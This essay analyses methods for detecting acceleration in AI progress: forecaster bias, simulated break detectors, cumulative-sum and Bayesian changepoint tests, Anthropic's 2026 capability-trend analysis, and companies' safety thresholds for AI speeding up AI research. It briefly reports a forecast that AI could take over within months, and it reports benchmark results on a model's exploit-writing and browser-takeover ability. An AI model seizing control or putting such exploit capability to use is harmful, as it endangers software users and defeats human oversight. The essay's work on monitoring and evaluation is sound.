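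Filtering is the hardest to demonstrate because it requires knowing why someone gave a result little weight. No published study seems to have directly tested whether AI forecasters filter, but accusations that they do are easier to find. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that many of the revisions after METR's report on Anthropic came from people "fixing their failure to update previously", since the AI companies had already described the pace of their internal work. He also reported that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

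Forecasters can reply that METR had seen data that outsiders had not, and that an independent estimate deserves more weight than a company's claims about itself. Mowshowitz asked them what they had expected such a report to contain. If they had answered that question a month earlier, their answers would largely have settled the dispute. A forecaster who had predicted that progress was twice as fast as before but kept an old timeline would have been slow to update, while one who had predicted no acceleration would have learned something new from the report.

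Bad luck can explain individual misses, such as the result that arrived on the last day of Steinhardt's first year, or a gold medal won with exactly enough points. It is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' record on AI in the persuasion tournament. The probability that several things all happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, however closely they are related. The superforecasters' figures therefore imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four AI outcomes. The limit for the experts was 8.6%, so bad luck is a more plausible explanation for their record.

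Counting each low forecast separately would overstate the evidence that the misses weren't just chance, though. The misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue all followed the same acceleration, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Together with the 2022 surprise, they form two fairly separate episodes in which forecasts were too low.

### Asking the same people twice

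Repeated forecasts by the same people, before and after a surprise, could distinguish the four explanations much better than final scores can. Suppose a benchmark index comes in 5 points above a forecaster's prediction and, based on past surprises, 3 of those points should carry over into the next forecast. Researchers also observe how the forecaster responds to an equally informative surprise on a subject where the forecaster has no trend to defend.

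| Explanation | Change in the AI forecast | Change on the other subject | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low a rate | 3 points | 3 points | Keep beating the forecast until the forecaster raises the rate |
| Slow updating | 1 point | 1 point | Beat the forecast by less and less if progress returns to its old rate |
| Filtering | 1 point | 3 points | Keep beating the forecast until the forecaster abandons the old trend |
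| Bad luck | 3 points | 3 points | Fall on both sides of the forecast |

The first and last rows differ only in the later results, so a single surprise is not enough to tell them apart. Asking forecasters for the yearly rate they assumed, as well as their final number, would help.

LEAP comes closest to having such data. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. The panel therefore responded to nine months of rapid progress. But nobody knows the right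 answer for 2040, so these figures cannot show whether the experts' rise of 0.2 was too small.

The same exercise with short-term questions would be more informative, because researchers could compare each revision with the eventual result. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes an online survey that came close to this. The 2025 forecasting survey of 421 people happened to be open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so researchers can compare forecasts made before and after the news. However, the forecasts could differ simply because different kinds of people answered late. Comparing each person's own forecasts from before and after the news avoids that problem.

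A study of filtering would also need to record how forecasters judge the evidence, because even repeated forecasts would not reveal their reasons. Researchers could ask panelists how reliable a benchmark is before a new model's score comes out. They could then show half the panel a score that fits the trend and the other half a score well above it, and ask again. Some extra suspicion of the surprising score would be justified, but a loss of confidence much larger than the benchmark's error rate could justify would suggest filtering. Researchers could also check whether panelists' written explanations criticise a benchmark only when its results contradict their expectations. Murphy and colleagues had collected 1.7 million words of such explanations by 2025.

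AI forecasting systems would allow a cleaner experiment. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Developers can erase a system's memory, give it only the information available on some past date, and run it again with different instructions. They could tell one copy that capability grows at a constant rate, give another no assumption about growth, and compare how much each changes its forecast after the same surprising result. This would show whether a stated assumption is enough to make a machine discount evidence, but it would miss any effects that reputation and past commitments may have on human forecasters.

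Studies of human forecasters are limited mainly by the number of surprises. Even if hundreds of panelists react to one unexpected model, the study still has only one case, and luck could have affected it. Researchers would need to follow the same panelists through several surprises, including some in which AI did worse than expected. Without those disappointments, they couldn't distinguish people who sensibly raise their forecasts from people who raise them whatever the evidence.

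## Break detectors tested on simulated data

Real surprises in AI progress are rare, but researchers can simulate as many as they need. They can choose the date on which a simulated record speeds up, then measure how often and how soon an automatic detector finds the change. They can also simulate records with no change to measure the detector's false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), ran such a test in 2025.

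### How the simulation worked

Ho and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They drew a trend line for capability that rises steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and 2, 4 or 8 times as fast afterwards. They scattered simulated models along it at random dates, with random noise in their capabilities.
2. They created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the original rate.
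3. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.
4. They used the remaining scores to estimate each model's capability, as the ECI does, without using the true values.
5. They fitted two line segments to the estimates for the leading models. The fit chose the date of the break as well as the slopes.
6. They divided the second slope by the first and reported an acceleration if this slope ratio passed a threshold.

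With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the rate within two to three months when every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The detector found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling, even though a fourfold acceleration pulls away from the old trend three times as fast. One possible reason is that some of the early detections were partly luck, because the detector also raised many alarms when nothing had changed. Its false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They refer readers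 to an appendix for details of the false alarms, but the appendix does not discuss them.

The false alarms are likely due in part to fitting the second slope to very few models. The invented index used earlier rises 14 points a year, with six new models a year and a scatter of 3 points. A line fitted to three successive models has a 14% chance of rising at least 28 points a year, even though the true rate is still 14. With six models, the chance is below 0.1%. Requiring six models would prevent most of these false alarms, but the forecaster would have to wait a year for them. The risk of a false alarm is also higher when a detector can place the break at any date, because it checks many stretches and any of them could be steep by chance.

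### The supply of models

The short delays depend on having a lot of data. The example in the appendix has 600 models spread over the ten years from 2020 to 2030, or 60 a year, and Ho and colleagues also tried 40 to 120 a year. These rates are realistic as a count of all models, since their real dataset had 179, mostly from 2023 or later.

The simulation is less realistic for leading models. With the example's noise setting, 95% of simulated models fall within about three months' progress of the trend line. Real models vary much more, because developers also release small, cheap or specialised ones. GPT-4.5 came out two months after the full version of o1 but, by Ho and colleagues' own estimates, was about four months of progress behind it. A rough calculation suggests that 12 of the 60 simulated models each year would set a new record, while METR's time-horizon data contain only 15 record-setting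 models from 2019 to late 2025.

In the simulation, 15 new models arrive in three months. In the example with six models a year, 15 models would take two and a half years to arrive. A detector that takes three months to detect a break in the simulation could therefore take much longer on the public record of leading models.

The simulation is also simpler than real AI progress in other ways. Its capability trend has at most one slope break and no level jumps or gradual curvature, either of which could lead a two-line fit to report a break. Each simulated model has a single level of ability, so none is much better at programming than at mathematics. The formula in the appendix adds noise only before the acceleration. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation worked that way, changes were easier to detect.

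### What an alarm means

A false alarm rate of 38% makes an alarm weak evidence unless accelerations are common. Suppose the detector catches 90% of real accelerations, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated. Neither figure comes from Ho and colleagues. In 1,000 such situations, there would be 100 real accelerations, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also raise 342 false alarms in the other 900 situations.

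chance that an alarm is real = 90 / (90 + 342) ≈ 21%

So an alarm would double the forecaster's probability of an acceleration but still leave it well below half. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, lowering the probability from 10% to about 2%, because only 10 of the 568 situations without an alarm would involve an acceleration.

| False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real, if 10% likely beforehand | If 30% likely beforehand |
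|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 89% |
| 14% | 42% | 73% |
| 38% | 21% | 50% |
| 54% | 16% | 42% |

The 30% column could apply to a forecaster who already has other evidence, such as reports that AI is speeding up research inside a company. Two detectors that use the same scores will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second would help less than if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes and these error rates, an alarm from both would raise a 10% probability to 38%.

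### The detector's verdict on 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on real scores. It put a break in April 2024 (a chart caption gives March), when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their original scale. The slope ratio was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so the detector did not report an acceleration. Including sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

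Epoch AI later estimated a slope ratio of 2.2 for reasoning models, so this was probably a real change that the rule narrowly missed. If estimation errors are symmetrical, a threshold of 2 will miss half of all changes whose true ratio is exactly 2. A threshold of 1.5 would catch more real doublings but raise more false alarms. Reporting the estimated ratio with its margin of error would be more informative than a yes or no, because forecasters would treat 1.95 and 2.05 as nearly the same result.

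Ho and colleagues call their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest borrowing from time-series statistics and sequential testing, in which an analyst decides after each new observation whether to raise an alarm. Cumulative-sum charts and Bayesian changepoint detection are two established sequential methods. Structural-break tests are a third option, and researchers have already used one on AI scores.

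### Cumulative sums

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954, and it became a standard tool of industrial quality control. It accumulates small surprises in the same direction. After each new model, a forecaster updates a running sum, S:

new S = max(0, old S + points above trend − K)

The chart signals a change when S exceeds a limit, H. The allowance K keeps ordinary scatter from building up in S, and resetting negative sums to zero keeps earlier results that fell below expectations from hiding a new rise. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting K to half the shift the user wants to detect. No other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects a shift of that size faster on average.

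To detect a lasting rise of 3 points in the invented index, K should be 1.5. With H at 12, six models might produce this record:

| Model | Points above trend | Change before any reset | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | +2.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | +3.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 5 | +3.5 | 13 |

The sixth model triggers the alarm. None of the six scores was more than 6 points above trend, so a forecaster who judged each score separately and required a larger gap would have flagged none of them. The chart could therefore help against filtering, because the earlier surprises stay in the sum even if the forecaster found a reason to dismiss each one.

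Engineers rate such a chart by its average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The table below assumes six models a year and uses a standard approximation for the second and third columns. The last column assumes the rate doubles to 28 points a year and ignores random scatter.

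| Limit H | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 3-point jump | Delay for a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 5 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 6.5 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 56 years | 17 months | 8 months |

A limit of 12, or four times the scatter, is reasonable in a factory that takes hundreds of measurements a week. For AI, a limit of 6 might make more sense, because few forecasters need to go 56 years without a false alarm. The doubled rate triggers an alarm sooner than the jump because the gap between it and the old trend keeps growing.

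These figures assume that the forecaster knows the old trend and the usual scatter, and that errors in different scores are independent. People forecasting AI progress have to estimate the trend from a short record, and a small mistake in that estimate eventually looks like a change. If the true rate has always been 16 points a year but the forecaster uses 14, the sum passes 12 at the 13th model, after about two years. Errors shared between models also cause false alarms.

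Re-estimating the trend after every release would reduce the first problem, but it could hide a real acceleration. Suppose an index gains 14 points in the first year, and each year's gain is 3 points larger than the last. By the sixth year the gain is 29 points, more than double the first year's, but a baseline updated annually would never reveal the doubling because no year's gain is even 1.25 times the previous year's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares companies' criteria, including Anthropic's test of whether progress has doubled in speed, recommends measuring the baseline over a fixed period.

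### Bayesian changepoint detection

A cumulative-sum chart does not give the probability that something has changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, described a method that does. It tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change, and assigns a probability to every possible value. Earlier Bayesian methods mostly divided up a finished series, whereas this one updates as each observation arrives:

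1. For each possible run length, calculate how probable the new observation was, given only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply that figure by the run length's previous probability, so that runs which predicted the observation well gain weight.
3. Move a share h of the total weight to a run length of zero, which represents a new change. Let the remaining runs grow by one.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

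The share h is the chance of a change at each step. If there is one change every five years and six models come out each year, h is 1/30. Suppose scores usually scatter by 3 points around the trend, a change typically moves them up or down by 8 points, and three models in a row score 6 points above the old trend. The probability that a change has occurred rises from 3% before the first model to 7% after it, 31% after the second and 73% after the third.

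The first surprising score has little effect because the new level could be almost anywhere after a change, so a score of exactly 6 points above trend was not especially likely even after a change. Once the first score gives a rough idea of where the new level might be, the next two scores fit a change much better than they fit the old trend.

The result depends heavily on h. A forecaster who expects a change only once every 20 years would reach 40% after the same three models, instead of 73%. There are few past changes from which to estimate h, and supporters of the gradual and abrupt views would choose very different values. The method therefore cannot settle their disagreement, but using it requires each side to state its assumption and apply it consistently.

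In its basic form, the method also assumes that observations between changes are independent and vary around a constant level. A steadily rising index has no constant level, so it would look like a series of changes. Forecasters could give the method each model's distance from the old trend, as in the example, or replace the constant level with a sloping line, since the design allows other statistical models. Using the gain from one model to the next would work less well because the gains are not independent. If one score is too high by luck, the gain leading to it will look too large and the next gain too small.

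Adams and MacKay also assume that the data after a change are unrelated to the data before it. This suited one of their examples, a drill passing from one layer of rock into another. But AI progress after a slope break continues from the level it had already reached, and a method that ignores this wastes data relearning that level. The waste mattered little with 4,050 measurements from the drill or three years of daily stock returns, but it matters to AI forecasters with six important releases a year.

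### Testing for a break at an unknown date

A structural-break test checks whether two lines fit a record so much better than one that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, applied one to leading AI models. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks in which a model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes and runs the code. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time that a model and the best human expert on each task need to reach the same score. A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half as much as the expert.

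They considered a break at every model's release date that left at least three models on each side. For each date, they calculated

F = ((E₁ − E₂) / 2) ÷ (E₂ / (n − 4))

where n is the number of models, E₁ is the squared error of a single line, and E₂ is the combined squared error of two separate lines. Two lines have two more fitted values than one and four in total, which explains the 2 and the 4. With 17 models, one line left 18% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier unexplained, and two lines left 4%. Those rounded percentages give an F of about 23. The published value is 26.5.

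Choosing the best of many dates makes a chance result more likely, just as trying many rival curves does. Jaffe and Sherburn corrected for this by creating 3,000 artificial records with no break and searching each one in the same way. Fewer than one in a thousand had an F-statistic as large as the real record's.

The best-fitting date for the break was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before then and every 3 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months). The date was less certain than the break itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks and runs, that date fit best only 48% of the time, and the date of a nearby release usually fit best otherwise. Software such as *Rbreak* (2026) also reports a confidence interval for each break date, which helps prevent forecasters from attributing a change to whichever model came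 out that day.

A second measure from the same experiments showed no clear break. It compares the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, and it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. A change as large as the one in December would occur by chance 12% of the time. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, final quality rose 1.6-fold while the compute multiplier rose eightfold. The two measures can differ this much if experts make slow progress late in a task, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the same score many hours sooner. The break therefore shows a change in how efficiently models reach a given result, but not necessarily in how good their best results are.

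The break also appeared in a plot of the multiplier against the ECI instead of time. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. So this skill would have accelerated even if the index had kept rising at a constant rate, and a detector that monitored only the index would have missed the change.

The test rejects a single straight line, but it can also do so when the scores follow a smooth upward curve. Jaffe and Sherburn noted that the scores lay above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would if growth had been slow and then fast. To show that the change was sudden, they would also have to compare the two-line fit with a smooth curve.

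The break was also found in hindsight, using 17 models covering more than three years. A forecaster running the same test as results came in would have needed at least three models after the break before the test could consider that date. GPT-5.4, one of the first models after GPT-5.2, had a lower multiplier (0.21 against 0.28), so an acceleration would have been hard to see in early 2026. The result was weaker without the two newest models, with 82% of the resampled records still showing a break, compared with at least 91% in every other check.

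### Detecting rising acceleration

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes looking for rising acceleration instead of a single break. The first derivative of capability is the speed of progress, and the second is the acceleration. The third, which Orban calls the jolt, measures how fast the acceleration is changing. He hypothesizes that AI capability has a sustained positive jolt.

He tested a detector on simulated records that followed exponential, S-shaped or jolting growth. The detector smooths each record, estimates its derivatives, and looks for peaks and patterns that last long enough.

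| Noise | Jolts detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real, if 10% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% | 56% |
| High | 85% | 15% | 39% |

The last column applies the earlier alarm calculation to Orban's results. These look much better than the results of Ho and colleagues, but the two simulations used different data and tested for different changes. Orban's main text also doesn't give the number of observations in each simulated record or the size of the noise, leaving these settings to an online repository. The results therefore don't show that his detector would outperform theirs on real AI scores.

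The paper does not test the hypothesis on real AI data. Its section "Empirical Evidence and Results" describes how someone could analyse benchmark records and then reports the simulations. A case study of AI agents also uses simulated records, because Orban could not find suitable real ones. He acknowledges that validation on real data remains to be done, though he writes that his "empirical explorations" support the hypothesis. Simulations can show that a detector recognises the patterns its designer put in, but not that AI progress follows those patterns.

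The definition also has a problem, because ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, already has a positive third derivative. If C = e^(kt), the jolt is k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever C is growing. Orban says that a positive jolt alone does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, but he treats it as the sign of faster-than-exponential growth. The jolt also depends on the choice of scale. A time horizon that doubles steadily has a positive jolt, but its logarithm rises in a straight line and has zero jolt. A forecaster looking for faster-than-exponential growth could check whether the logarithm curves upwards, which requires only a second derivative.

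Third derivatives are also very sensitive to noise. The simplest estimate combines four successive scores as

fourth − 3 × third + 3 × second − first

which makes the random scatter about 4.5 times as large as that of a single score. In the invented index, that is about 13 points. If the rate doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the same calculation changes by only 2.3 points. Smoothing can reduce the noise, but it needs more scores and spreads a sudden change over a longer period. With six releases a year, the change would usually be visible as a growing gap over the old trend long before it was visible in the third derivative.

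## Alarms raised by developers and evaluators in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic tested its own models with a detector much like the one Ho and colleagues had simulated, and found a sharp acceleration in progress. The newest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations that maintain important software. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's rate of progress had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. Anthropic nevertheless denied that AI had doubled the pace of its research, which would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

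### How Anthropic measured the acceleration

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. It uses the same formula but includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

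For each of its own models, Anthropic took the highest-scoring setting. It dropped models that had not beaten all their predecessors and fitted two lines to the rest. Ho and colleagues had estimated the date of the break as part of the fit, but Anthropic tried three fixed dates, the releases of the three models before Mythos Preview. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

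The range is wide because few models came after each break. Only Mythos Preview came after Opus 4.6, and it followed two months later. On Anthropic's chart, it scored about 161 and Opus 4.6 about 152. If that 9-point gain were wrong by 2 points in either direction, the rate between the two models could be from 42 to 66 points a year. The same error in the 16-point gain since Opus 4.5 would give a range of only 38 to 49.

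The score was less certain because most of the benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, and easy benchmarks distinguish poorly between very capable models. Under the index's formula with a slope of 0.1, a model at 161 would score 95.7% on a benchmark of difficulty 130, and a model at 166 would score 97.3%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. On a benchmark of difficulty 161, the same models would score 50% and 62%.

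Anthropic also checked whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears, by refitting the whole index at each earlier release date using only the data available then. This backtest is useful because a ratio of 1.86 would mean little if half of the earlier models had produced similar ones. But Anthropic published no ratios from these refits, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual Mythos Preview was. Anthropic described the slope ratio as relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but later in the same document wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with such changes.

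### Why Anthropic denied that AI had doubled its pace

Anthropic gave four reasons. The most direct was that it had identified the advances behind the gain and interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic acknowledged that this reason is the hardest to substantiate publicly because the research details are secret, though it gave external reviewers some additional information. Researchers answering honestly could still understate AI's help, since they may not notice how much many small time savings contributed.

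Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the acceleration is not evidence of what Mythos Preview itself will contribute to research. Outsiders can check this argument without inside information, but it does not rule out that earlier models contributed to the acceleration.

The third reason was about productivity. In an informal poll with 130 responses, staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic argued that research also needs computing power, so this would less than double overall progress. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. If progress depends on a fixed power, e, of productivity, that estimate implies

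2 = 40^e, so e ≈ 0.19

A fourfold productivity gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. But this conclusion depends heavily on e, and Anthropic did not publish its estimate of e. If e were 0.4, the same gain would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and a gain of less than sixfold would double the speed of progress.

Finally, Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Outsiders cannot check these cases, and Anthropic admitted that it had looked mainly at claims of success, so its investigation could expose exaggerated contributions but was unlikely to find overlooked ones.

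Mythos Preview had exceeded the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out a dangerous level of ability. It relied mostly on the judgement of the official in charge of its safety policy, who concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model.

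That autumn, METR guessed that AI had caused most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace since October 2025. This gives some reason to doubt the denial, because that period includes the months before Mythos Preview. Both judgements could be right if AI's contribution grew rapidly after April. Otherwise, Anthropic's interviews probably missed much of that contribution.

### A level jump or a slope break

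Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic compared both models' AECI scores with a trend line through its earlier models' scores. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

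Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. If so, Anthropic had added a more capable class of model while its Opus class kept improving at the old rate. That would be a level jump, because introducing a larger class raises scores only once. But Opus 4.7 could not show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because Anthropic's staff first got access to an early version on 24 February, which left little time for it to affect a model released in mid-April.

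Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not go beyond Mythos Preview, and it was also on the old trend. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, with a version called Fable 5 for general use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. In July, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 and Mythos 5 at 161.3, too close to tell apart.

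The table compares these results with two explanations. A level jump would add 5.8 points once. A slope break would raise the rate to about 29 points a year, starting with the release of Opus 4.5. Either would put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line.

| Model | Gap expected after a level jump | Gap expected after a slope break | Approximate gap from published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
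| Mythos Preview, April | 5.8 points | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Mythos 5, June | 5.8 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5, July | 5.8 | 10.5 | 2.9 |

The results fit a level jump better, and the shrinking gap suggests that Mythos Preview's first score may have been partly luck. This evidence is weak because Anthropic refits all the scores for each new report, so the last column mixes slightly different versions of the index, and because the 95% intervals for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 extend at least 4 points in each direction.

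Opus 5 also makes it harder to attribute the whole jump to model size, because it was the first Opus model above the trend. It scored roughly 5 or 6 points more than Opus 4.7 after a little over three months, a rate of about 21 points a year, or one and a half times the old rate. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not interpret it as a further acceleration. It left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio, as it had Opus 4.7 and 4.8, even though Opus 5 had the highest estimated score so far. Leaving it out did not hide an acceleration, since Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by only 0.8 points after six weeks, a rate of 6 or 7 points a year.

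In the summer of 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have favoured the view that AI capability had jumped to a new level, though Mowshowitz dropped that view after METR's autumn assessment.

### Why the industry's trend barely moved

The record on Epoch AI's public index, which is the best score from any developer, kept rising at its earlier rate through June. A jump by a developer that was behind may raise the record little or not at all. Suppose one company's best model scores 155 and a rival's scores 151. If the rival's next release scores 157, the 6-point gain is a clear break from the rival's own trend, but it raises the record by only 2 points, less than two months' progress at 14 points a year.

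The two indexes also include different tests. Anthropic's internal benchmarks may reflect the skills it trains for, which would favour its own models, and the public index may include too few tests of those skills. Anthropic acknowledged that another reasonable choice of tests could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

A company's own trend is better than the industry record for detecting whether AI is speeding up research inside that company, because a rival's lead could hide the change in the industry record. The industry record is better for forecasting the best AI available anywhere. But outsiders have trouble following Anthropic's trend. A statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI noted in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that the company had published its internal ECI scores only in a hard-to-read chart, so the consultant had to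 extract the values from it.

### The alarm about hacking

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, not its slope ratio. The company reported a leap in the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Critics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released without catastrophe.

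Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

The critics' mistake was reasonable because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the first benchmarks used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, so even the stronger version could not score much higher. The difference was clearer on newer tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found that the April version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had succeeded in 10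 attempts.

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test exploit writing, so the result is weaker evidence of progress in finding vulnerabilities. The best evidence of that was a count of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. If their spending on the search had risen tenfold, a 262% increase would mean they found fewer vulnerabilities per dollar. In curl, a widely used program whose code other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit writing was real, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

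All-or-nothing scoring makes progress in hacking look more sudden too. ExploitBench gives models 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and breaks each attack into 16 steps. Anthropic reported these results:

| Model | Average steps completed when encouraged to continue | Complete takeovers in about 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 5.6 | 2 |
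| Claude Mythos 5, June | 10.8 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 10.1 | 99 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of steps rose less than twofold, but complete takeovers rose about fiftyfold. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity and attributed its skill to general improvement.

### Companies' thresholds for the pace of research

The leading developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards if AI speeds up AI research enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares how three of them define "enough".

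| Company and document | Speed-up required | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of it | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantial acceleration after the use of AI in development | Historical rates |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

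Google DeepMind's threshold includes no number, so outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's is more specific, requiring a generation of improvement, such as that from its o1 model to o3, in about four weeks. Anthropic also has a separate test, which a model would meet if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic's threshold is hard to check because it compares actual progress with what would have happened without AI help. Suppose that progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, but extra chips and staff would have raised it to 21 anyway. AI has then made progress only a third faster, and the threshold has not been met. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and hiring more people could be enough to trigger a threshold based on the overall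 pace.

More worryingly, AI could accelerate progress while the trend stays steady, which Anthropic treats as good evidence that no such acceleration has happened. For example, if easy improvements were running out, progress might have fallen from 14 points a year to 7 without AI's help. If AI doubled it back to 14, the threshold would be met even though the trend stayed steady. Measures of how much research AI is doing, such as the index Anthropic published in September, could help reveal this, but capability scores alone could not.

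### Five times faster for three months

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum that outsiders could calculate from benchmark scores. A company would cross it if AI made progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The calculation uses the company's best models and a broad index such as the ECI:

rate of improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ time between the models

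alarm if rate of improvement ÷ baseline rate ≥ 5, and the models are at least three months apart

If a company releases models more often than that, the new model is compared with the most recent one that is at least three months older.

The fivefold rate and the three-month period come from OpenAI's definition, if "several months" means three. At five times the normal rate, a company makes 15 months of progress in three months, 12 more than usual. At Anthropic's standard, double the normal rate for a year, it makes 24 months of progress in 12, which is also 12 more than usual. But the fivefold standard is harder to trigger because the extra progress must come in a quarter of the time. That makes it suitable as a minimum that all three companies could accept.

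For Mythos Preview, the calculation uses Opus 4.5, since Opus 4.6 was only two months older:

- **Recent rate.** The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
- **Baseline.** It rose from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- **Ratio.** 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.66, well below 5.

Ignoring the three-month condition and starting from Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.29. These figures are approximate because the scores come from Anthropic's chart. The ratio would have been 3.2 with the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic later calculated for its old trend. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175, rather than 161, to reach a ratio of 5 on the original baseline.

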